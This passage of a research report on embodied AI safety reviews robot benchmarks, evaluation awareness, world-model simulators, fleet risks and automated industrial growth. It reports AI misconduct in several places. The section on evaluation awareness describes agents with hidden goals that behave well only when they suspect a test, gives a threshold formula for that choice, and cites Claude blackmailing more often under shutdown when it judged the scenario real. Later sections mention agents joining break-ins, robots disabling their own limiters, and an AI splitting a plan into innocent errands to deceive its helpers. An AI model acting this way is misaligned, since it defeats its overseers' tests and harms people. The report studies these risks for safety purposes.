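The oldest safeguard is a separate controller with fixed limits on speed, force and distance. Robey told Penn Engineering that such limits were often enough when robots worked in predictable places. But limits on speed and force won't stop a robot from serving peanuts to somebody with a nut allergy, because it can do that slowly and gently.

A robot therefore needs both kinds of protection, and a single fault should not disable both. If the planner and the checker rely on the same camera and it steams over, neither will detect a child beside the stove. A sensor that detects nearby objects without the camera could still stop the arm.

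### What researchers have studied and neglected

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) reviews more than 500 papers and sorts the field into five layers: perception, cognition, planning, action and interaction, and "agentic" systems that have memory and can use tools. Perception has had a lot of attention, and the survey lists 29 methods of attacking computer vision alone, the earliest from 2017. Its summary of threats has only one type of attack on cognition, which covers how a robot reasons about a scene, compared with three each for perception and planning.

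According to the survey, researchers have overlooked three problems: how easily a robot goes wrong when it combines several senses, how unstable its plans become when someone is manipulating it, and whether people can trust it in open-ended situations. A care robot faces all three in an ordinary day. Many of the survey's 500 papers are about vision or language models in general, and it includes them because their results are relevant to robots.

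Nearly every threat in the survey's summary involves an attacker, but the accidents in IS-Bench and Butter-Bench, such as putting an apple on a dirty plate or driving off the stairs, happened without one. A household is much more likely to have an accident like these than to face a deliberate attack. Feng and colleagues argue that safety and security need to be analyzed together, because a laser aimed at a sensor and an unlucky reflection can cause the same perception failure.

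### Will the market fix it?

One could see these problems as ordinary faults in early products, which companies fix because customers complain and a robot that keeps breaking plates won't sell. Some of the evidence fits this view. Telling the model that its robot had wheels was enough to make it avoid stairs, 200 pictures greatly improved how well one model kept within physical limits, and Google DeepMind reports further gains in 2026.

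This works best for frequent faults that buyers notice. Buyers can easily count finished chores, but they may not know how many the robot finished unsafely. In IS-Bench, the Qwen model's job completion rate fell by 17 percentage points when it had to list the risks first. A company that competes on how many chores its robots finish has a commercial reason to leave that instruction out, unless training can produce the same caution with a smaller drop in finished jobs. Feng and colleagues say that the industry already concentrates on precision and cost and treats security as an afterthought.

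Some of the harm also falls on people who did not buy the robot, such as the staff named in the confidential document or a visitor whose wheelchair it moves. They can complain, but they can't switch to another supplier.

Rare accidents are even harder for a market to correct, because a company may not see any before the product goes on sale. Suppose a household robot seriously injures someone once in every 10,000 days of use. A company acting in good faith could test it for 1,000 robot-days and have about a 90% chance of seeing no injuries. If the company then sold a million of these robots and people used them every day, there would be about 100 serious injuries a day.

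## Would an AI with a good model of the world be harder to test?

If customers can't foresee a robot's rare accidents, the company has to find them in testing. A test is useful only if the robot behaves the same way in a customer's kitchen. A better world model could make that less likely by helping the robot notice that it is in a test. World models can also make a robot's predictions harder to read, and a company that uses one as a simulator may be testing its robot in a simulation that gets the physics wrong.

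### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. Parmar (2026) argues in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* that world models make tests easier to detect, because an agent that can simulate its surroundings can in principle simulate its own evaluation. Parmar imagines an agent with a hidden goal that its developers would not want. The agent estimates the probability *p* that it is being tested, behaves well if *p* is above a threshold *τ*, and otherwise pursues the hidden goal.

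Parmar leaves the threshold open, but a simple calculation shows what it would depend on. Suppose the agent gains *G* by misbehaving in a real home and loses *C* by misbehaving in a test, because its developers retrain it. Misbehaving pays on average only if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pC*, so the threshold is

*τ* = *G* / (*G* + *C*)

If *C* is nine times *G*, the agent behaves well whenever it estimates the chance of a test at more than 10%. Developers could therefore make such an agent behave the same everywhere by making tests harder to distinguish from ordinary days. They could also give it more reason to expect a test on an ordinary day, for example by running unannounced checks in the homes of customers who had agreed to them.

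A good world model could help a robot recognise a simulated kitchen by the simulator's mistakes. Suppose the robot starts with a 1% estimate that it is in a test, then sees water move in an odd way that is twice as likely in a simulator as in a real kitchen. Its estimate rises only to 2%, but after ten independent oddities of this kind it reaches 91%. A robot with a cruder model of water would not notice these oddities.

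Something similar has already happened with software. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated computer systems, the model correctly pointed out inaccuracies in the simulation, according to *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026).

Parmar's own experiment is about how a small change to a sensor reading spreads through a world model's predictions, which is a different problem. His argument about tests also depends on the agent having a hidden goal, which a world model doesn't supply. But a robot without a hidden goal might still be more careful during a test, as a learner driver checks the mirrors more often with an examiner in the car. Evaluation awareness can hide bad choices much better than it can hide a lack of skill. If a robot spills water because it can't predict how the water will slosh, recognising the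 test would not help it.

### Evidence from text agents

Tran makes a similar argument to Parmar's and cites a study in which Anthropic put 16 models in simulated situations where they faced shutdown. Claude used blackmail in 55.1% of cases when it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% when it concluded that it was a test. The model reached these conclusions itself, so the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways. The gap is still large enough to worry anyone who relies on such tests.

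Training can also make models more aware of their situation. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to scheme (pursue goals covertly). The models then behaved covertly less often, but their situational awareness increased, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests.

Models may recognise tests without mentioning it. *The Evaluation Differential* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 voiced awareness of being tested in about 9% of transcripts in one evaluation. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Four openly available models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, where guessing gives 0.5. This means that, given one transcript of each kind, they would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 80% of the time.

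A model that thinks a test isn't real can also behave worse in it than it would in reality. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) distinguishes a model that recognises an alignment test, and so may behave too well, from one that thinks its surroundings are fake, and so may misbehave more than it otherwise would. For example, a robot that recognised that a child-sized dummy was not a child might pour hot water near it because nobody could get hurt.

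### Evidence from robots

Nobody appears to have tested whether a better world model makes a robot better at recognising when it is being tested. The closest evidence comes from *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that gives leading models hazardous tasks, both as single questions and as step-by-step control of a simulated robot. Where the models' reasoning was visible, it suggested that they suspected a test in 19% of the single-question episodes and 6% of the step-by-step ones. They rarely remarked that their surroundings were simulated, even though the camera images were not photorealistic.

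Most of the suspicion came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not. Two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. If suspicion caused the difference, simulated tests would understate the danger. The table shows by how much, assuming that the model never suspects a test in real use. The last column shows the same calculation with the blackmail figures.

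| Share of test runs in which the model suspects a test | Unsafe robot actions measured | Blackmail measured |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 55% |
| 20% | 36% | 45% |
| 90% | 26% | 11% |

But suspicion may not cause the safer behaviour, since an obvious hazard could both make a model suspect a test and be easier to avoid. *SayDo* also found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that the correct behaviour might be to refuse, then decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured. A model that recognises a test can still guess wrong about what the testers want.

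### A kettle full of gel

Testing a robot in a real kitchen would remove the clues that come from unrealistic simulation, but not those in the task itself. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) takes this distinction from earlier work on text agents. A knife, a bottle of bleach and a doll on the same counter could reveal the test, because few families leave them together. An experiment on evaluation awareness therefore needs an ordinary job and a clue that the engineers can add or remove.

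Engineers could ask a robot to carry a kettle of cold water across a kitchen and then tidy up. In half the runs, chosen at random, they would replace the water with a gel of the same weight that doesn't slosh. The gel is a sign that someone has arranged the scene, but only a robot that can predict how water moves would notice it. The engineers would then count how often the robot skips a precaution that has nothing to do with the kettle, such as turning off the stove. They would repeat the runs with a cruder world model in the same robot.

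If the gel made the robot more careful with the better model but not with the cruder one, that would support Parmar and Tran. The engineers would also need some runs with an innocent surprise, such as a cupboard door that sticks, to check whether anything unexpected makes the robot more careful. If the true rates matched DeepSeek's 39% and 24%, about 150 runs with water and 150 with gel would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing that the effect depends on the world model would take roughly 1,250 runs, plus those with the sticking door. That is a lot of runs, but a company with a fleet of robots could do them.

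### Reading a robot's predictions

Engineers would have to infer less from behaviour if they could read what a robot expects to happen. *SayDo* could detect suspicion only where the models' reasoning was visible. A JEPA model predicts an abstract representation, so there is no sentence or picture to inspect. Tran writes that when a system like this fails, engineers can see only the consequence, such as a botched task. Parmar considers planners that use such representations the most dangerous kind of world model, because errors pass into actions without any step that a person can read.

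Tran also reports a more optimistic view from Nabla, a clinical AI company partnered with LeCun's AMI Labs. Nabla says that such systems reason over an explicit internal state, which would give regulators a clear audit trail. Both views may be partly right. A robot can save its internal state at every step, so investigators would know exactly which numbers it held before it dropped the kettle, but they would still have to work out what those numbers meant.

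Early work on VLA models suggests that engineers can recover some of the meaning. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, examined a part of each transformer layer that adds together a large number of fixed vectors:

output = *f*₁(*x*)*w*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)*w*₂ + …

The vectors *w* are the same for every input *x*, and the numbers *f* determine how much each one contributes. Häon and colleagues matched each vector to the tokens it makes more likely. In the vision-language model behind one robot model, for example, one vector made "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys" more likely. Many vectors still had recognisable themes after the model was trained to output only movements.

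Häon and colleagues then steered the models by choosing vectors with a shared theme, such as "slow", and fixing their *f* values at a set level. In simulation, the "fast" vectors moved the gripper about 28% further on average than the "slow" ones. They also tried this on a real robot arm controlled by π0-FAST, a relative of π0.5, with ten runs for each setting:

| Task | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
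| Put a toy penguin in a basket | "Low" | The lowest path |
| Put a toy penguin in a basket | "High" | Much like the unsteered model |
| Put a toy seal on a plate | "Slow" | The smallest movements per step |
| Put a toy seal on a plate | "Fast" | Much like the unsteered model |

Steering had more effect than adding a word such as "low" to the instruction. In the speed test, however, the arm carried out only the unsteered movements while the researchers recorded what the steered model would have done, so the "slow" result shows only that steering changed the model's output. The researchers had also fine-tuned the model on demonstrations with varied heights and speeds, so it had already seen examples of the behaviour they were trying to bring out.

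This is a weaker safety device than an ordinary speed limit in the motor controller. Häon and colleagues warn that vectors for "slow and careful" may be hard to separate from those for "slow and stuck", and that a vector's meaning can change between tasks. The experiment is more valuable as evidence that concepts learned from language still influence a robot's movements after robot training. Engineers who can find the concept "slow" in a model might one day also find concepts such as "child" or "this is a test".

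The method depends on a vocabulary, which π0-FAST inherited from a vision-language model. A JEPA model trained only on video has no words to match its vectors to. Engineers could train probes on it instead, but they would have to decide in advance what to look for.

Reading a robot's concepts may not reveal what it will do, either. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) traced failures in vision-language-action models to the part that produces movements, because probes could read the grounding information with over 99% accuracy.

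The tools can also mislead engineers. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes a study of five VLA models in which averaging activations across tokens destroyed information the models needed to act, even though the reconstructed activations looked accurate.

### Is the simulator right?

Developers of text models have made tests harder to recognise by basing them on real use. In one method, they remove identifying details from real conversations and have a new model continue them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's rates of evaluation awareness in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, a much smaller gap than in traditional tests.

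A robot company could replay recordings from homes in the same way, but only until the robot moved differently from the one in the recording. From then on, a simulator would have to generate what the robot's cameras would have recorded. If the simulator is a learned world model, the company needs to know whether its predictions are accurate.

Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) argue in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, that AI governance should cover the worlds in which developers train and test systems. So far, it has concentrated on what systems generate and what they may do. They call this concern the validity of the learned environment. In their example, a world model understates the risk of skidding in rain. A car trained in it learns to drive too fast, then passes a test in the same model because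 the test contains the same mistake.

A company worried about evaluation awareness could make a simulator very hard to recognise by building it from the robot's own world model, since the robot would then see nothing that surprised it. But the simulator would also share the robot's mistaken expectations, so testing the robot there would be a poor way to find them.

Zhang and colleagues say that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging a world model in safety-critical use. Their criticism comes partly from within the industry, since one of them, Fei-Fei Li, runs the world-model company World Labs. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* proposes that whoever deploys a system should validate the learned environment for its intended use. For example, a video model might be good enough for comparing two ways of gripping a cup but useless for testing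 a robot near boiling water.

### How well a video model predicted real robots

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared a learned simulator with reality in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They fine-tuned the Veo 2 video model on robot data. Given the first images from a robot's four cameras and a series of planned movements, the fine-tuned model generated what the cameras would show next. A VLA model then chose its next movements from the generated images, so the VLA model could attempt a whole task without a robot. People watched each eight-second attempt and marked it as a success or a failure.

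The researchers tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics model in a simulator, on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and ran the same tests on real two-armed robots. They ran more than 1,600 real trials, including later tests in altered scenes. The simulated results ranked the versions accurately, but success rates were lower in the simulator than on the real robots.

The researchers then changed the scenes by adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. For the best version of the robot model, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would reduce performance the least and the unfamiliar object the most. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship, but this compares only a few conditions.

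They also measured how badly the simulator misordered the conditions. For each condition, they took the largest gap in real success rate between it and any condition the simulator had wrongly ranked above or below it. The average of these gaps was 0.06, where 0 means a perfect ordering. With four conditions, for example, a simulator that swapped two whose real success rates were 12 percentage points apart, and ordered the rest correctly, would score (0.12 + 0.12 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.06.

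Other learned simulators make different errors:

| Simulator | Agreement with real robots | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Veo, in Choromanski and colleagues' tests | Correlation of 0.86 across altered scenes | Success rates too low |
| *DreamFAR* (2026) | Correlation of 0.71 across six combinations of robot model and task | Progress usually too high |
| *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025) | Arm movements realistic, contact with objects less so | Too low for familiar actions, too high for unfamiliar ones |

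The last pattern is the most dangerous, because the simulator shows the robot succeeding too often when it does something unusual. A video model that has mostly seen successful grasps might show a cup rising from the table even though the gripper missed it. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) sets a useful standard by requiring generated videos to follow the robot's actions faithfully and match real outcomes, as well as look realistic.

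A simulator that ranks robots correctly can still help a developer choose between two versions, but safety usually requires an absolute answer, such as whether the robot will burn someone less than once in 10,000 days. Engineers can use real trials to correct a simulator that is consistently too optimistic about picking up cups, but they won't have enough real burns to correct its predictions about burns. Task success is also a poor substitute for safety, because a robot that fails to pick up the kettle lowers the success rate without hurting anyone.

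### Dangers nobody can stage

Despite these faults, simulation may be the only way to test the situations that matter most. Li and colleagues point out that it would be unethical and illegal to test systematically whether robots harm people. Engineers can use dummies, but dummies don't move unpredictably like people, who might snatch a hand away or suddenly reach for a handle.

Simulation also lets engineers test rare situations many times. Suppose a child reaches for a kettle on one day in 500, and the robot burns the child in one of every 20 such cases, or once in 10,000 days. A thousand days of testing in real homes would include only about two cases of a child reaching. In a simulator, engineers could start 1,000 episodes with the child already reaching and expect about 50 burns. They would still need data from homes to find out how often children reach for kettles. And if the simulator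 understated the risk and produced only 10 burns, the company would estimate one burn in 50,000 days, which is too low by a factor of five.

Choromanski and colleagues used their simulator mainly to find dangerous behaviour rather than to estimate how often it occurs. They generated scenes in which the robot could stay safe only by combining the instruction with what it saw. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand as it reached for the block. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. The researchers then recreated the scenes with real props, and the real robot made the same mistakes.

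Using a simulator to find possible accidents is much easier to defend than using it to claim that a robot is safe. If the simulator shows an accident that could never happen, engineers lose only the time they spend trying to recreate it with props. If the accident could happen, they can fix the robot before it hurts anyone. But the report gives only examples, so we can't tell from it how many real dangers the simulator missed. Objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in the simulator's videos, and an eight-second episode is too short to show a robot putting a kettle on the stove and never coming back to it.

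## How much more harm could an AI do if it could act physically?

One household robot with a kettle can burn only the people near it. Some researchers worry more about what an AI with a harmful goal could do with thousands of robots, or with one robot placed where it could do much more harm.

Today, an AI that wants to cause physical harm often has to persuade a person to act for it. In *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026), published by the Physical AI Safety Institute, Bear Häon and Kaylene Stocking argue that capable robots would remove that limit. In their most extreme example, a robot collects the parts of a weapon, assembles it and leaves it in a crowded place without anyone's help. The AI controlling the robot might do this because a user had tricked it, a hacker had altered it, or its training had gone wrong.

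### People as a bottleneck

A plan that needs people can fail because somebody refuses, makes a mistake or calls the police. Suppose a plan needs ten helpers, and each has a 20% chance of realising what is going on and reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports it is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

If robots replaced eight of the helpers, the chance would rise to 0.8², or 64%.

But people report a plan only if they suspect something is wrong. An AI could divide the plan into ten innocent-looking errands, such as collecting a parcel or renting a van. If each person had a 2% chance of becoming suspicious, there would be an 82% chance that no one would report the plan. In this example, deceiving ten people helps the AI more than replacing eight of them.

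Häon and Stocking cite a lawsuit against Google, which alleges that its chatbot Gemini gave a man the address of a storage unit at Miami International Airport and told him to stage an accident that would destroy a truck, its records and any witnesses. The truck didn't come while he was there, and he gave up waiting and went home. Häon and Stocking write that a robot wouldn't have been held back by needing a human. By their own account, though, the man didn't refuse, and a robot would also have needed the truck to arrive. If the allegations are true, they are better evidence that a chatbot can find someone to act for it than that it needs a body to cause physical harm.

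Häon and Stocking accept that today's AI systems could more easily get people to act than control a robot well enough to do the same job. Their argument is about the robots that companies are now spending billions of dollars to develop.

### Harm that is hard to undo or stop

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who founded the research group Convergent Robotics, add several risks to this argument. First, physical actions are often irreversible. A burn can't be undone the way a deleted file can be restored from a backup. The harm may also come some time after the action that caused it. A robot could lead to an injury without hitting anyone if it gently handed a knife to a toddler, and an automated laboratory could make a dangerous compound without any abrupt movement.

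They also warn that a fleet of robots is hard to recall. Suppose a company needs to stop 100,000 robots in people's homes, and 98% of them obey a command sent over the internet. A hundred technicians, each making five visits a day, would need four days to stop the other 2,000. If a hacker had made every robot ignore the command, the technicians would need 200 days. Many owners could switch off their own robots, but the company couldn't count on every owner being at home, or being strong enough to stop a robot that resisted.

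A permanent internet connection makes recall quicker, but it could also let a hacker reach every robot at once. Some attacks don't need a connection. Alt and colleagues describe trials in which text on posters and bags got past the safeguards of real robots, under varied lighting and from different angles. If every robot in a fleet runs the same model, a poster that fools one will probably fool the rest.

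A fleet of robots that could not recharge would eventually run out of power, but this protection is already weakening. Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that demonstration robots from the Chinese company UBTech can swap their own batteries.

Alt and colleagues have two other technical worries. A robot with good enough hands could remove a safety device, such as a speed limiter, from its own body. In the extreme case, robots could build and maintain other robots, including copies of themselves. Current machines are a long way from this. UBTech's Walker S2, for example, needs a person to change its hands when it switches to a different kind of task.

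### How many humanoids there are, and what they do

China makes most of the world's humanoid robots, but estimates of how many it makes differ by a factor of two. An official at the industry ministry said in October 2026 that production had exceeded 40,000 by the end of June and should pass 100,000 for the year (*China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*, 2026). Global Times (2026) interprets the 40,000 as production in the first half of 2026, but the official's words could include earlier years.

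An industry group also reported a figure of over 40,000, this one for humanoid robots shipped in the first half of the year. China Economic Net's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) notes that the group didn't disclose how it counted. Three market research firms reported much lower totals for the whole world, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026), The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) and WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026).

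| Who counted | What they counted | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese industry ministry | Robots made in China | Over 40,000 |
| Chinese industry group | Robots shipped by China | Over 40,000 |
| IDC | Robots shipped worldwide | Nearly 25,000 |
| Counterpoint Research | Robots shipped worldwide | Over 22,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | Robots shipped worldwide | About 19,100 |

Differing definitions of a humanoid may explain the gap better than unsold stock does. El Diario's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that the manufacturer Unitree objects to its rival AgiBot counting wheeled machines with a human-like upper body. Unsold stock probably doesn't explain the gap, since Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025 and booked sales of 5,215, a difference of only 9%.

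Most of these robots work outside factories. According to Counterpoint figures reported by El Diario, 33.6% went to entertainment, 27% to research and producing training data, 19% to guiding people around public places, 12.8% to manufacturing and 4.9% to logistics. If those shares apply to about 22,000 shipments, fewer than 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in six months. Smart Analytics Global says that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70%, but its commercial category might include robots that entertain shoppers.

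Their abilities are also limited. UBTech says the Walker S2, which moves parts, stacks boxes and checks for defects, is 30% to 50% as productive as a human worker, and the target is 80% by 2027. At a Beijing trade show in August 2026, one robot inspected high-voltage cabinets, and another shut a gas valve, cut the power and aimed a fire extinguisher without remote control (Global Times, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026). A robot that can close a gas valve can probably open one too. However, these were exhibitors' demonstrations, so they don't show how reliably the robots would work in a burning building.

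### Robots that build robots

The number of robots could grow much faster if robots built them. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, set out this idea in 2025 and calls it an industrial explosion. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss three phases. At first, AI directs human workers. Then "autonomous replicators" take over, machines that can make more of themselves without human labour. In the last phase, machines build things with atomic precision. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week.

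Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, makes a more detailed estimate and finds slower growth. Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, starts with US government tables of what 402 industries buy from each other, such as how much electricity and ore an aluminium smelter needs. Other tables list each industry's machines and buildings. Binder then assumes that robots and computer chips replace all the workers, and uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which the industries could expand together.

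The main reason growth would speed up is that more output could go into growth. Americans consume about four-fifths of what their economy produces, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Building many more factories would be pointless without people to staff them. If robots could staff them, each factory could help to build the next. In a simplified version of the model, the doubling time is

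ln 2 / (*s* × *g*)

where *s* is the share of output that goes into expansion and *g* is the annual growth rate if all of it did. If *g* is 83% a year, the economy doubles in 10 months when *s* is 1 and in 20 months when *s* is 0.5. Binder also gives 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output.

It takes about 15 doublings to go from 100,000 robots to 3.7 billion, roughly the size of the world's labour force, because

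log₂(3,700,000,000 / 100,000) = log₂ 37,000 ≈ 15.2

The estimates of how fast an automated economy could grow therefore lead to very different dates.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time for 15.2 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | The fast case that Davidson and MacAskill discuss | 3½ months |
| 1 year | Binder, with nearly all output reinvested | 15 years |
| 20 months | Binder, with half of output reinvested | 25 years |
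| 2 years | Roughly Binder's figure without fossil fuels | 30 years |

The number of robots might not follow this curve at the start, because existing factories could switch to making them. In Binder's model, the number rises from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. Electricity would grow more slowly at first, taking about four years to double and another two to double again. Most of the robots in the model would be factory arms, excavators, cranes and other machines rather than humanoids.

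Binder's estimate depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. He says current systems are not close to this. He argues that such an AI could also control robots, because jobs such as mechanical engineering already require spatial reasoning and physical prediction. I think he underestimates the difference between predicting a movement and making it. A person can understand exactly how a surgeon ties a knot and still be unable to tie one. But Binder has a good reply. People have handled radioactive material and performed surgery through remote-controlled machines, so the hardware can do skilled work if something controls it well enough.

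The low productivity of today's robots would not necessarily prevent an industrial explosion. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock and was as productive as a person paid $30 an hour. If it were 30% to 50% as productive, it would take 12 to 20 weeks. These estimates leave out repairs, the cost of running the AI, and the wages of the person who changes the robot's hands.

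Tasks that robots can't do are a bigger obstacle. Binder replies that if people were still needed for one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, so production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. But that is only 4.3 doublings. The economy would then stall unless someone had automated the remaining tasks, which Binder expects to happen. It could stall earlier if those tasks took years to learn.

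Fast growth in robot sales is not yet evidence of an industrial explosion. Smart Analytics Global expects shipments to rise from about 60,000 in 2026 to half a million in 2030, doubling about every 16 months. That is close to Binder's rate, but people would still do much of the work. A better sign would be rapid growth that continued while the number of workers in mines, power plants and robot factories fell.

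### Who would control the robots?

An industrial explosion could change the balance of power between countries. Binder points out that if output doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead can produce four times as much as its rival. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. If a country with a fifth of world output doubled its output twice while other countries' output stayed the same, it would produce as much as all of them combined. They also discuss whether authoritarian states might lose the race to AGI but still win the race to expand industry.

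Robots could also weaken citizens' power over their own governments. Binder argues that rulers have had to answer to people partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. He compares an automated state to one that lives on oil revenue and can ignore its population. The comparison suggests a risk but not an inevitable outcome, since democratic institutions have survived in oil-rich Norway.

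Alt and colleagues apply a similar argument to coups. A general who wants to seize power needs soldiers to follow the order, and some may refuse. With enough automation, the number of people who have to agree could fall from thousands to a few. I think this is the most convincing of the political arguments, because the robots would only have to obey, without being cleverer than soldiers or having goals of their own. But they would have to be able to hold buildings and streets, which today's humanoids can't do, and the plotters would need control of the software. The danger would therefore depend on how many people had to approve an order or a software update.

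Alt and colleagues also expect robots to concentrate wealth, because running a fleet requires factories, supply chains and repair centres as well as computing power. The market for humanoids is already concentrated, with AgiBot and Unitree shipping about three-quarters of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint. But a company that sells robots does not necessarily control them afterwards. Power is spread more widely than the shipment figures suggest if thousands of businesses own the robots and can choose their software, but less so if the manufacturer can change the software on all of them.

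Dependence could be harder to reverse than ownership. Alt and colleagues point out that companies have already redesigned warehouses and ports around machines. Workers who no longer do a job lose the skills to do it or supervise it. Alt and colleagues compare the result to cities that planners built for cars and now struggle to change. A government might be able to switch off a hospital's robots in a day, but the hospital could need months to train people to replace them.

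### World models and national security

Some military concerns about this technology don't involve robots that build things. Tran describes three ways world models could help armed forces or hackers, mostly in tentative terms such as "could" and "may". None of the three is based on a demonstration with a world model.

| Possible use | What exists now | What a world model might add |
|---|---|---|
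| Designing weapons with less physical testing | Specialised, often secret simulators that states have checked against decades of tests | One general simulator that needs less expertise and fewer test sites |
| Flying drones without GPS | Drones that estimate their position from their own motion or match camera images to the terrain | A richer picture of the surroundings from onboard sensors |
| Attacking industrial plant | Attacks that can require years of work by a state | A model of how a plant responds, learned from industrial data |

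The drone claim is the most plausible in the near future, because it extends something drones already do. A drone that navigates only by estimating its speed and direction drifts off course. If its speed estimate is wrong by 1%, its estimated position will be off by 200 metres after 20 kilometres. A model that recognised buildings and roads could correct this, and an error of a few metres would often be acceptable.

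Weapons design requires much more accurate predictions. A video model that sometimes shows solid objects passing through barriers is a poor guide to the stress on a missile flying at several times the speed of sound. Tran says states would still have to check a world model's predictions against reality. This would be difficult for a state without test data, the kind of state she thinks would gain the most.

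Tran's argument about attacks on industrial plants is stronger, though also untested. She writes that the hard part is understanding the system well enough to cause a particular physical effect, rather than getting into it. A hacker who can open valves may not know which one to open, or for how long. A world model trained on data from similar plants could help the hacker work this out, but they would still need information about the specific target.

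In February 2026, according to Tran, a team attacked a generative driving model, a type of world model, by altering the spatial data it relied on so that vehicles appeared or disappeared in its videos. Evaluators judged up to 55% of the attacks successful. The corrupted videos still looked normal, but training on them made a driving system's planning about 20% worse. An enemy could use this method to make a country's vehicles less safe without physical access to them.

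### Harm without a robot

AI agents caused serious security breaches in 2026 without having bodies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models at three organisations during misconfigured tests.

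Software also spreads more easily than robots. AgiBot took six months to ship about 8,600 humanoids, by IDC's count, but anyone with enough computers can start thousands of copies of an agent without building anything. An agent that breaks into a factory or power plant may be able to use the machinery there, so an AI can cause physical damage without a robot of its own.

Hiring people is also cheap. At $30 an hour, four hours of work costs $120, while even Unitree's child-sized G1 robot costs around $13,500. An AI with access to money would have little reason to use a robot to collect a parcel. Most people will do this kind of job without asking what it is for, and their hands are more dexterous than any robot's.

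Robots would help an AI most with plans that people would refuse to join if they understood them, or that need a lot of work over a long time. An AI that relies on people can lose their help if they become unwilling to work for it, for example because they discover its goal. An AI with robots that can repair each other, generate their own power and make spare parts would not have this weakness.

### Which harms need physical reach?

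One way to sort these harms is to ask whether an AI could cause them with only computers, money and the people it could hire or deceive.

| Harm | Does it need robots or other machines under the AI's control? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A robot burns or crushes someone by accident | Yes | The robot's own movement causes the injury |
| AI keeps an economy running without human workers | Yes | People have to do the physical work otherwise |
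| A few people seize power without soldiers' support | Yes, if they need to use force | Machines have to replace the soldiers |
| An AI attacks a building or a crowd | No, but they make it easier | People can do it, but they may refuse or report it |
| A government or company watches people at home | No, but they make it easier | Phones already record people, and a robot adds a camera that moves |
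| A few companies gain most of the wealth | No, but they make it easier | Software could do this alone, and robots extend it to manual work |
| An AI hacks computers, steals money or blackmails people | No | The AI can do it online |
| An AI helps someone design a weapon | No | It only has to provide information |

The categories in the table are not fully separate. An AI could buy robots with money from hacking, or use a stolen password to control someone else's. Training in the physical world could also make an AI better at tasks that don't involve robots. Alt and colleagues raise this possibility because many cognitive scientists think acting in the world helps people learn. If they are right, an AI that learned from a body might become a better hacker, even if it never used the body to hurt anyone.

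Two of the harms that require physical reach also require far better robots than any company sells today, but today's robots can already cause accidents. Companies are putting robots into warehouses, shops and homes long before those robots could run a factory by themselves, so the first people they hurt will probably be customers and co-workers.

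## What do existing laws and standards for robots cover?

Suppose a family owns a humanoid robot that runs on a VLA model and does the housework. The manufacturer sends it a software update overnight. The next morning, the robot carries the kettle to the table faster than before and spills boiling water on a visitor's arm.

Ideally, someone would have tested the update against a clear definition of safe behaviour, and the visitor would know whom to ask for compensation. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed US, EU and UK rules for robots, self-driving cars and AI agents, and concluded that they left serious gaps. Some of those rules have changed since, mostly in the EU, and China has begun to write its own.

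### Is a household robot a machine?

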